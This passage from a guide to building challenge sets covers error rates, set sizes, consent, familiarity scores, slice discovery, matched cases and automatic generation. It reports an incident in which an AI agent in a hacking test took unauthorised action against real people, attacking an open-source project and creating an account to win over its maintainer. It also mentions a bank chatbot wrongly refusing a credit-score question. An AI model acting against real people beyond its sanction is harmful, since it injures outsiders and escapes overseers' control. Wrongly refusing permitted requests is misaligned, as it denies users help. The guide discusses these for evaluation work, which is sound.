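On this set, according to OpenAI, individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims in each response. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per response and gets 4% of them wrong, while GPT-5.5 makes 25 and gets 3.08% wrong, which is 23% fewer. If each claim is equally likely to be wrong, whatever happens with the others, the chance that a response contains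 at least one error is:

> GPT-5.4: 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 55.8%
>
> GPT-5.5: 1 − 0.9692²⁵ ≈ 54.3%

That is a reduction of about 3%. The average number of wrong claims per response falls only from 0.80 to 0.77 because the extra claims nearly cancel the gain in accuracy. Clustered errors could have a similar effect. If a response goes from five false claims to four, the error rate per claim improves, but the response still counts as having an error.

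The example assumes that "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer wrong claims. Taken literally, the phrase would mean 23% more correct claims, which is possible only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right. Either way, the rate per response matters more to someone who relies on a whole answer, while the rate per claim matters more to someone who wants a single fact from it.

Neither rate shows whether the model has stopped making the error the user flagged. Since the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI has therefore reported separately whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged ones significantly less often. It reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures, particularly at settings where the model spends little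 time reasoning. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes the test.

The measure of repeated errors fits the purpose of a challenge set better than the other measure, but both are needed because a model could avoid the flagged error by making a different one or by leaving out the subject.

Outsiders can't check these results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the Astra card gives almost no detail about an internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. They may have meant a test other than the flagged set, but the card doesn't give that set's size either. Forlini also found that the hallucination rate for Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI attributed such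 changes to corrections and to differences between model versions, settings and runs.

### How many cases a set needs

Anthropic advises teams to start testing an agent with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change to the system tends to have an effect large enough to detect with a small set. If a change cuts the failure rate from 80% to 20%, failures in a set of 30 fall from 24 to 6. A change to a mature system may cut the rate only from 5% to 4%, a difference of half a case in a set of 50. Anthropic therefore expects mature agents to need larger and harder sets.

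Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, suggest reading about 100 traces to discover failures. They say an automatic rule then needs only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail for each condition, plus any important edge cases. A language model grader needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, because the team has to check its judgement. Of these, 10% to 20% can go into the grader's instructions, 40% to 45% are used to refine the grader, and the rest are kept for one final test.

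They would also like 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the refining and the final portion, where possible. Each portion would then need at least 60 examples. Since each holds at most 45% of the total, a team needs at least 134 labels, and 100 would be too few. The set that a team runs after every change often grows to 100 examples or more. Its size depends on how many workflows and known failures it has to cover, and on keeping it cheap enough to run often.

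Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks for a first set to guide development, while Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels for validating a grader, so their advice is compatible. Both recommendations come from experience rather than from experiments that compared sets of different sizes.

The number of failures in a set can matter more than the total number of sentences. At a failure rate of 5%, the invented team's 200 large-number sentences contain only 10 failures, too few to show much about which kinds of number the model gets wrong. The team could add 40 real errors that its unit test found, provided it stores them separately and leaves them out of the failure rate.

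The set should also contain cases where the suspected remedy would be wrong. Anthropic learned this when it built tests of web search for its chatbot, Claude. Tests that only check whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. In the invented example, a fix that forces the model to copy every number exactly would do well on sentences like "The deposit is 1,250 dollars". But it would also stop the model from turning 5:30 pm into 17:30 or "2 billion" into *2.000 millones*, and this will show up only if the set includes such sentences.

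### Consent and personal details

Real requests can contain names, addresses, medical complaints and bank balances, and not every user has agreed to let a company study theirs. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations through the new model to forecast how often it would produce forbidden content. It used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models.

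Such limits affect what a set can contain. If the invented team's contracts with banks forbid it to read their text, its log will have no bank statements, where large numbers are common and mistakes are expensive. The team can write some sentences like those in bank statements itself and record that it did. It should also check what each permission covers, because a user who agreed to help improve the model may not have agreed to let outside translators or another company's model read the text to grade it.

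De-identification, the removal or replacement of details that could identify someone, can alter a test case. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the model seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that de-identification caused some false alarms, and that these may have affected the two models differently. It doesn't explain how, but one possibility is that de-identification removes a name or date from the user's message and the model being tested fills in a plausible one, which a grader would count as a fabrication. A model that fills such gaps more often would then appear less truthful.

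In the invented example, a filter that replaces every sum of money with "AMOUNT" would make the set useless, because the sentences would no longer contain a number for the model to change. The team could instead replace 1,250 with a number of the same form, such as 3,480. It must then run the model again, since the logged translation belongs to the original sentence. If the model translates 3,480 correctly, the edited case no longer shows the failure the customer reported, although the difference may be a clue to what triggers the failure.

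How to filter out personal details depends on what the set tests. Replacing "Mrs Álvarez" with "the customer" should do no harm in a test of numbers, but it would remove the cue needed to test whether the model gets people's gender right. Automatic filters can also leave in too much. An exact sum, a date and a street may together identify someone even without a name, so a person should read each case after filtering. The team should also keep a protected link from each case to the original request, so that it can find and delete a customer's sentences if that customer withdraws consent.

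## Building a set from unfamiliar topics

Comparing the log of user requests with the training data can show which topics are unfamiliar to the model. Nobody has to suspect a failure first, as is usual with a log search, or write a rule for each kind of error, as with a unit test. The method does assume that the model does worse on unfamiliar requests. The invented translation team, whose training data are mostly news and film subtitles, might look at the recipes, tenancy agreements and gaming chat that its users send.

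Sentences don't come with categories to count, as a classifier's inputs do, so Robertson and colleagues designed Angler to estimate coverage from the text itself.

### How Angler finds unfamiliar requests

Robertson and colleagues worked with about 47,000 training sentences and proceeded as follows:

1. A separate language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. A program called UMAP flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map and tries to keep neighbours together. The researchers tried about 200 combinations of settings and chose one that spread the training sentences out but preserved local clusters.
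3. A kernel density estimate turns the points on the map into a smooth surface. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every training sentence and averages the hills, so the surface is high where training sentences are crowded.
4. Each logged sentence gets a familiarity score, which is the logarithm of the surface's height at that sentence's position. To save time, the researchers calculated the heights once on a grid of 200 by 200 cells and looked up the cell for each sentence.
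5. A topic model, a program that groups texts by subject and lists typical words for each group, sorts 50,000 of the least familiar logged sentences. The 100 largest topics become challenge sets.
6. Logged sentences have no reference translations, so the researchers picked 15 sentences at random from each topic and added any training sentences with similar embeddings. These do have references, which makes it possible to calculate ChrF, a measure of how many short strings of characters a translation shares with its reference.

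The familiarity score of a sentence at position (x, y) is:

> FA(x, y) = ln [ (1/n) × Σ exp(−½ dᵢᵀ H⁻¹ dᵢ) ÷ (2π√|H|) ]

Here n is the number of training sentences, dᵢ is the displacement of (x, y) from training sentence i, and the sum runs over all n sentences. The bandwidth matrix H sets the width of the hills. With a bandwidth of one in every direction, dᵢᵀ H⁻¹ dᵢ is the squared distance.

Suppose there are only three training sentences, at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and two logged sentences, at (0,0) and (3,3):

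| | Logged sentence at (0,0) | Logged sentence at (3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances to the training sentences | 0, 1, 1 | 18, 13, 13 |
| Sum of exp(−½ × squared distance) | 2.213 | 0.00313 |
| Divided by 3 × 2π | 0.117 | 0.000166 |
| Familiarity score (natural logarithm) | −2.1 | −8.7 |

The surface is about 700 times higher at the first position than at the second. If the hills were twice as wide, the scores would be −3.3 and −5.0, a much smaller gap. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same map.

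Robertson and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a public English–Chinese model and public text in place of real logs. One topic, about headaches and fevers, has an average ChrF of only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model translated one of its sentences, "The fever burns you out", as "fever will burn you to death", an error that people writing unit tests would be unlikely to anticipate.

Other topics were of little use. One had the keywords "haha", "lol", "so" and "you", and some sets from Apple's own logs contained mostly spam, fraud or automated messages. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a filter that keeps such topics out of a test set of chatbot prompts. A language model rates every prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, and the builders drop topics with a low average rating. That filter would suit a translation service less well, since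 many people want short, casual messages translated.

Keeping only the largest topics also excludes many prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that a topic model split the prompts on a website for comparing chatbots into 600 topics. The largest topic held 1% of the prompts and most held under 0.5%, so the 100 largest could hold little more than half of all the prompts.

The ChrF scores are the least reliable part of the procedure because they are computed on training sentences near the topic, not on the logged sentences in it. The model may translate sentences it was trained on better than new ones. An unfamiliar topic will also have few training sentences near it, and those probably resemble the topic's more ordinary sentences. A high score is therefore weak evidence that users get good translations, though a low score is more informative unless the reference translations are poor.

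Robertson and colleagues did not test whether the model translates these topics worse than others, and they suggest having professional translators grade the sets to find out. They also note that sentences with similar meanings may not be equally hard to translate. One practitioner who tried the tool suggested also grouping the sentences by length.

### What the familiarity score measures

UMAP adjusts distances to the local spacing of the points, which makes crowded and sparse regions look alike. In *ScaleMAP*, Poorna and Cicerone (2026) compared the spacing of neighbours before and after flattening. In a standard collection of clothing pictures, the original spacing explained only 5% of the variation in spacing on the map. *MAPLE* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that UMAP spreads dense regions too widely and squeezes sparse ones. Angler measures density on a map of this kind,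 so its score may miss much of what it is supposed to capture.

UMAP also places a new sentence near the training sentences most like it, even if none is very similar, so a strange request can land in a crowded area of the map. A team can avoid both problems by measuring distances between the original embeddings instead of on the map. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) does this for pictures, using embeddings from a separate model. The results depended heavily on the choice of that model, and one trained on a narrow range of pictures did much worse.

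The embeddings can also hide a gap in coverage. In the invented example, "The deposit is 12 dollars" and "The deposit is 1,250 dollars" would probably have similar embeddings because both sentences are about the same thing. If the training data contained many small deposits and no large ones, the large ones would still look familiar, and the team would miss the number error.

Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues introduced the familiarity score in *Designing Data* (2023). They calculated it from the activations of the model under test, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. Their model predicted how people were holding their phones, using motion data from 33 people's phones. Many of the least familiar recordings were distorted, but others came from people with unusual combinations of traits, such as an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone. The score did not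 distinguish between the two kinds, so someone had to inspect the recordings.

Activations can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar, because the model has not learned the features that set it apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily. A common distance measure scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the three training categories, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

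### Whether models do worse on unfamiliar input

Image classifiers tend to be less accurate where training examples are sparse. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) ranked test pictures by a risk measure that is higher where training examples are sparser. Discarding the riskiest pictures raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Hopkins and colleagues also found lower accuracy for groups with many unfamiliar recordings. When they replaced some of the most familiar training data with new recordings from people similar to those in the least familiar recordings, accuracy rose for the groups where it had been low but fell somewhat for the groups where it had been high.

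For language models, most of the evidence concerns facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents are in its training data. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts. Models have since improved greatly, but in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) still find failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge.

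*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. Each question had two documented answers, such as the two birth dates that different sources give for Mother Teresa. The three best models gave neither answer, or added a wrong one, on only 2% to 3% of questions, but they gave both answers on only about half. An obscure page can be about a famous person like Mother Teresa, so the low failure rates may overstate how well the models know obscure subjects. The results also suggest that a model may know the common version of a fact but miss the rarer one, which a test with a single correct answer per question would not reveal.

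*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The largest model correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions when the material was in its training data, but about 44% when the questions concerned later events. The researchers acknowledge that they made the second group harder by removing every question that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer without the choices. A model also can't be expected to know about events after its training, but it may well be able to translate a sentence on an unfamiliar subject.

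The evidence on translation is mixed. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) cites earlier findings that a model translates worse the more the test text differs statistically from its training text. Those findings come from comparing whole collections of text, such as news and medical leaflets, so they support choosing unfamiliar subjects more than unfamiliar sentences.

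Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted matching phrases in the training data of a family of small language models. For six European languages, translation was generally better where the training data contained more matching phrase pairs. But the models' word choices were strongly related to the frequencies of such pairs only for trivia questions, and not significantly for translation. A translation model needs enough text in both languages, but it can apparently combine what it has learned in ways it has not seen. Low familiarity should therefore predict failure less well for translation than for factual questions.

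A team can check the assumption on its own model. Suppose the invented team calls the least familiar 10% of requests "unfamiliar", draws 200 of these and 200 of the rest at random, and has a translator grade all 400 without knowing which are which. If 24 of the unfamiliar translations and 8 of the others contain a serious error, the failure rates are 12% and 4%, and the assumption holds for this model. Even so, the unfamiliar requests would account for only a quarter of all serious errors:

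> 10% × 12% = 1.2% of all requests
>
> 90% × 4% = 3.6% of all requests
>
> 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 3.6) = 25%

The other three quarters would be in familiar territory, where a search for coverage gaps never looks.

### Automatic slice discovery

A team that knows which outputs are wrong can look for patterns in the errors. A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, and slice discovery algorithms search for slices on which a model does unusually badly. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early algorithms relied on labels already in the data, while later ones group inputs by their embeddings, mostly for image classifiers. These algorithms require outputs whose errors have been identified, so the invented team could use one on translations that someone had graded but not on its raw log.

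In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such slices lead people to correct conclusions. They showed 15 computing students sets of 20 pictures and asked them to describe the kind of picture on which an object detector did badly. Some sets came from the algorithms Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. The researchers then gathered pictures that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

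The researchers could check 136 of the students' descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The figure was 73% for the Domino algorithm, 49% for the PlaneSpot algorithm and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Slices that seemed to have a clear theme were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group. For example, an algorithm might collect 20 pictures of giraffes behind trees that the detector missed, even though it finds most such giraffes. All three students who saw a given slice agreed on its theme only a quarter of the time.

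*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices only as a source of hypotheses. If an algorithm returned 20 bad translations of recipes, the invented team would sample recipes at random from the log and count how many the model translates badly.

Newer algorithms do better on benchmarks, but those tests are less realistic. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) presents one that beat Domino and PlaneSpot on a benchmark of 886 test settings, in which the correct slices are known in advance. In real data they are not, and *HiBug2* (2025) points out that the field has no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods. In one of its experiments, fixing a single slice also improved the model on slices that shared a trait with it, so several slices may have the same cause.

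Algorithms can also help find more members of a slice that someone has already described. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments. Their program repeatedly selected the errors whose membership in the slice was most uncertain, to be labeled as inside or outside it. For several slices, 2% to 10% of the membership labels were enough to sort the errors with competitive accuracy. This could save the invented team much of the reading once it has found a few bad recipes.

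Slice discovery can reveal only failures that occur in the data it is given. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a paper on image generators, avoids this limit by generating new inputs.

### When the training data are hidden

Teams that rent a language model usually can't see its training data, but they can use public web text to estimate how familiar a topic is to the model. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection supported each of the two answers to a question. Models were more likely to give both answers when the less common one had more support. But developers filter their data, repeat some of it and add private or machine-written text, so public counts may differ greatly from what a model saw. The researchers could therefore report only an association between the counts and the models' answers.

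Another option is to study a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo 2. A team can then count exactly how often something appears in the data, but its findings may not apply to the model its customers use. A model's training cutoff date also helps identify unfamiliar topics, since the model can't have seen anything later. This works for recent names, events and slang, but not for old, rare subjects.

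Asking the model whether its answers are right is less dependable. The largest OLMo 2 model that Ye and colleagues tested judged its own answers correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, but only about 54% of the time on later events. The smallest model did better on later events (61% to 66%) than on the training material (28% to 34%).

A team can always compare its log with its own test sets. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that displays a collection of sentences as a map, so that people can find gaps and write new sentences to fill them. A team could plot its test cases and logged requests on the same map and look for areas that contain only requests. These areas show what the team has not tested, though the model may have learned those topics thoroughly. If the team finds thousands of recipe requests in its log and none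 in its tests, someone still has to grade the model's answers to a random sample of them to find out whether it has a problem with recipes.

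## Writing matched cases to find what triggers the failure

Failures collected from a log often have several features in common. Suppose the invented team has found 40 sentences in which the model changed a number with a thousands comma. Most of the numbers are sums of money, many come at the end of the sentence, and many of the sentences are from invoices. Any of these features could be the trigger, but if they are just as common in sentences the model translated correctly, it may be that none of them is. Comparing random samples of sentences with large and small numbers helps, but those sentences also differ in subject, length and wording.

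Matched cases are two or more inputs that differ only in the factor suspected of causing the failure. If the model translates "The deposit is 1250 dollars" correctly but turns "The deposit is 1,250 dollars" into 250 dólares, then the subject, the currency and the size of the number can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both sentences. The result from one pair could be a fluke, so the team needs many pairs.

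### Changing one factor at a time

The team writes six new versions of each of its 40 sentences and counts how many translations still have the wrong number. These results are invented:

| Version | Example | Wrong, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The deposit is 1,250 dollars. | 40 |
| Neutral change | The deposit is 1,350 dollars. | 31 |
| Different currency | The deposit is 1,250 euros. | 30 |
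| Different position | 1,250 dollars is the deposit. | 29 |
| Larger number | The deposit is 31,250 dollars. | 33 |
| No separator | The deposit is 1250 dollars. | 6 |
| Smaller number, no separator | The deposit is 250 dollars. | 5 |

The team included a neutral change because it had chosen these sentences for having failed. Models make some errors haphazardly, so almost any edit will fix a few of them. The neutral change, altering one digit, fixed nine. Changing the currency fixed ten and moving the number fixed eleven, so there is little sign that either matters. Removing the comma fixed 34. Without the comma, 1250 fails about as often as 250, which suggests that size matters little. If the team had compared only 1,250 with 250, it would have seen nearly the same improvement and might have concluded that size was the cause.

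Starting from correct translations creates the opposite bias, because an edit can make those translations worse but not better. A team that adds commas to sentences the model translated correctly also needs to test a neutral change to the same sentences.

Sometimes two factors cause a failure only in combination. If the model failed only when a number had both a comma and a dollar sign, removing either one from a failing sentence would stop the failure. But adding just one of them to a sentence with neither would not cause a failure, so the team might conclude that both were harmless. When two factors look suspicious, it is safer to test all four combinations.

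Some combinations of features don't occur in normal text. English doesn't put a thousands comma in numbers below 1,000, so the team can't test the comma on its own at that size. Some edits also change more than intended. Moving the number to the start of the sentence, as in "1,250 dollars is the deposit", also makes the wording odd.

### Sets written by hand

The English-to-French set by Isabelle and colleagues is a good model for writing cases by hand. It has 108 short sentences in 26 categories, and each sentence contains one difficulty. Graders answer a yes-no question about how each translation handles that difficulty. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question is whether the French verb agrees with the plural "calls" rather than the nearer, singular "mother". Graders ignore every other mistake, so a translation with the wrong tense can pass. If a translation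 avoids the difficulty by rephrasing, they give no verdict.

The researchers also wanted to keep rare words from causing failures. With two exceptions, they used only words that appeared at least 100 times in the training data of their own systems.

Three native speakers of French graded translations from four systems, and all three agreed on 89% of them. Two of the systems were phrase-based, an older statistical design that assembles a translation from stored phrases. BLEU, in the last column, is an automatic score for how closely translations of ordinary text match a reference translation.

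| System | Correct on the challenge set | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 31% | 34.2 |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 32% | 36.5 |
| Neural | 53% | 36.9 |
| Google's neural system | 68% | not measured |

The extra French text raised BLEU by 2.3 points but the challenge score by only one percentage point. The neural system's BLEU was just 0.4 points higher than that of the system with the extra text, but it got 21 percentage points more of the challenge sentences right.

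Results for single categories are much less certain, since most contain only three to six sentences. Some differences are still convincing. Google's system got all six sentences with a stranded preposition right ("the girl he was dancing with"), while the researchers' own neural system got none. But a score of 67% on three sentences means only that one was wrong. Close variants can still reveal failures. Google's system correctly translated sentences like "I brushed my teeth" in the first and third persons but failed in the second, so it would have seemed to have mastered the construction if the second person hadn't been tested.

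The later set in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* has 506 sentences, including some nearly perfect matched pairs. *Mon fils est demeuré chez lui* can mean "My son stayed at home", because *lui* ("him") can refer to the son. In *Ma fille est demeurée chez lui*, the daughter stayed at some man's place, so "at home" is wrong. A system that always translates *chez lui* as "at home" gets only the first sentence right.

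Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to existing test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small changes to test cases from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed as well. A contrast set is one original case and its altered versions. Models did worse on the altered cases, by up to 25% on some datasets. The researchers also measured how often a model got every case in a contrast set right. The system that always writes "at home" would score zero on the pair by that measure, because it gets only one of the two cases right.

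HANS, a 2019 test set described by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tests whether models take a shortcut when deciding if one sentence implies another. The researchers suspected that models answered yes whenever the two sentences shared their words. They used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models they tested, including BERT, did well on an ordinary test set but mostly answered yes to the pairs where the shortcut fails. Without those pairs, the test set could not have distinguished a model that understood the sentences from one that relied on shared words.

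### Replaying an agent's behaviour

The same method can be used on tasks with many steps. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source project and created an account to win over its maintainer. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the internet in 122 attempts. According to the paper, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

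The model might therefore have attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model pursued the attack. A matched test would run the same scenario many times in a sealed environment, with the only difference being that the instructions in half of the runs would state that the maintainer is a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked about as often in both halves, a simple misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation. The test couldn't rule it out, because the model might not believe the instructions.

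Running the scenario on a second model would reveal less about the cause, because two models can differ in several ways at once, including how readily they recognise a test.

### Generating cases automatically

Hand-written sets are small because writing them takes time and expertise. Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, used a program that analyses grammar to find sentences in existing text where related words are far apart. This gave them hundreds or thousands of sentences for each difficulty, enough to score automatically, but the sentences were less well chosen than hand-written ones. For example, the program picked out sentences where the German verb *befinden* is far from its pronoun *sich*, although the verb always takes that pronoun and a translation system can ignore the pronoun.

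Language models can now write new cases on request. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool that does this for people who write prompts, the standing instructions for a language model. The tool first generates inputs that the current prompt is likely to handle badly. In one example, a bank's chatbot refuses to say how to manage a credit score during a job search because it mistakes the request for a question about employment. The user marks the answer as wrong and gives a reason, such as that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they mention other topics.

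The tool then writes three similar inputs that keep the supposed trigger and vary the context, a step Lee and Kahng call neighbourhood probing. The user grades the model's responses. If the model gets all three wrong, the reason probably applies beyond the first case. If not, the user can make the reason more specific. Finally, the tool suggests a new prompt and runs it on all the cases collected so far.

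All three new inputs contain the trigger, so they can show that the failure recurs but not that it goes away without the trigger. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning a job, whatever the topic, would also fail all three. Testing for this would require matched cases, such as a question about credit scores that doesn't mention a job and a question about savings that mentions one.

Lee and Kahng used four simulated users to test the step that generates difficult inputs. Each simulated user was a fixed set of if-then rules for moderating online comments. One rejected any comment containing profanity or insults. The model's decision was wrong by these rules for 63.5% of the inputs the tool generated, compared with 49.7% when they simply asked for inputs that would make the model fail and 3.1% when they asked for typical comments. A language model classified each comment so that the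 rules could be applied, and its classifications were right 89% of the time, so some apparent failures may be classification errors.

Another simulation tested the reasons and the neighbourhood probing together. After one revision of the prompt, accuracy on 20 real comments rose from 40.3% to 50.2% with both steps, but only to 42.8% without them. Because the simulation didn't test the steps separately, it doesn't show how much the probing contributed. In a longer simulation, accuracy was only 58.8% after eight revisions, although there were just two possible answers.

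The researchers also ran a study with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea. Each participant spent up to ten minutes writing a moderation prompt with the full tool and up to ten minutes with a version that had no generated cases or suggestions. The participants then labelled 20 real comments so that the researchers could compare the model's decisions with what each person wanted.

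| | Full tool | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Test cases that exposed a failure | 51.9% (93 of 179) | 26.7% (23 of 86) |
| Kinds of content covered, out of 24 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Agreement with the person's labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a single score between 0 and 1. With only 20 comments, one more or one fewer match can change it a lot. If a participant considered seven comments problematic and the model also flagged seven, F1 would be 0.57 if they agreed on four of them and 0.71 if they agreed on five. The average difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to about one comment per person.

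The share of failures was higher partly because the tool writes new cases that resemble known failures. The full tool also suggested reasons and rewrote prompts, so the better F1 score may have little to do with the test cases. Still, participants collected nearly twice as many cases in the same time. Some complained that the generated examples were too similar.

#### Automated search

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole search. It starts from benchmark questions and uses a language model to write new ones, either on untried topics or with small changes to an earlier question, such as a swapped name. The language model can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer. Another model grades the responses.

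The program has to decide which earlier question to build on. It prefers questions whose variants have often led to failures, but also gives a chance to those it has rarely tried. It calculates a score for each candidate and picks the highest:

> score = E/N + β × √(ln P ÷ N)

N is the number of variants the program has tried from that question, and E is the number of those the model failed. P is the number of tries from the question one level up, and β sets how strongly the program favours unexplored questions. Suppose P is 20 and β is 0.5. A question with six failures in ten tries scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. A question with one failure in two tries scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the program tries that one next.

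Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed 71% to 90% of the questions on five benchmarks, with 100 tries per benchmark. With AutoDetect, an earlier automated method, its failure rate was 38% to 67%. As with active learning, these figures measure how well the search finds failures, not how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

The program then groups similar failures. To describe a group, a language model receives some typical failures and some less typical ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. This comparison is useful, but the paired questions may differ in several ways, so the description is a hypothesis to test with properly matched cases. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no group.

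#### Speed and quality

Huang and colleagues estimate that a test case costs less than ten cents on average, far less than an hour of a linguist's time would cost. In their human audit, about 94% of the generated questions were answerable and about 94% had a correct reference answer.

A 6% error rate in the reference answers matters more when the model being tested is good. In these tests, GPT-3.5 failed 75% of the questions and GPT-5.2 failed 29%. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong in both cases and each counted as a failure, they would account for 9% of GPT-3.5's apparent failures but 22% of GPT-5.2's. A team should therefore check generated failures by hand before drawing conclusions about a strong model.

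Generated cases can also be unrealistic even when their answers are correct. A language model asked for difficult sentences containing numbers might write "Of the 1,250 dollars, 3,480 pesos and 2,114 euros, 999 were refunded", which no customer would send. For the invented team, editing real sentences from the log is safer, and a program can replace 1,250 with 1250 without changing the rest of the sentence. A language model is more useful for suggesting factors that the team hasn't thought of.

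### From the trigger to the cause

Matched cases identify what in the input sets off the failure, but they do not explain why the model reacts to it. In the invented example, the comma could cause trouble for several reasons. The last column gives a way to test each:

| Possible cause | In the invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the training data | Few training sentences contain a thousands comma | Count them, then train on some more |
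| Spurious cue | In the training data, a comma between digits usually separates items in a list | Write cases where the cue gives the wrong answer |
| Prompt | An instruction to "adapt punctuation" applies to numbers too | Run the same cases without the instruction |
| Retrieval | The system looks up a similar past translation and copies its number | Supply a past translation with the right number |
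| Model | The model handles long strings of digits badly | Run the same cases on another model |

A spurious cue is a feature that often goes with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Such cues are hard to separate from gaps in the training data, because a model learns to rely on a cue when it sees few counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues looked for training pairs in which every word of one sentence also appeared in the other. Always answering yes would have been right for 2,158 of these pairs and wrong for only 261. Tu and colleagues (2020) later found, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, that pre-trained models such as BERT resist a cue by learning from the few exceptions to it. When the exceptions were scarce, these models did no better than models trained from scratch.

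#### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A team that can train its model can test for a gap directly. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) describe how in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train the model a little further on a small part of the challenge set, then test it on the rest of that set and on the original test set. They distinguish three outcomes:

- If the model now does well on both, the training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
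- If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- If it improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original test, the two sets may conflict, for example because their builders labelled similar cases differently.

Some challenge sets for language inference and question answering stopped being difficult for models after a little training, while others remained hard.

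A good test result can mislead if the new training examples are too uniform. If a team trained its model on 200 sentences about deposits, the model might learn to copy any digits that follow "The deposit is". The team should leave other sentence types and other number formats, such as "2 billion", out of training and use them for the test.

Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of failures that ProbeLLM had found and questions the models had answered correctly. The models improved on error-prone questions, with the best results at 150 to 200 training examples, and their general performance stayed stable. This suggests that the failures came from a gap in the training data. But the original models had got most of the error-prone questions wrong, so even a change that made them no better overall could have produced some of the improvement.

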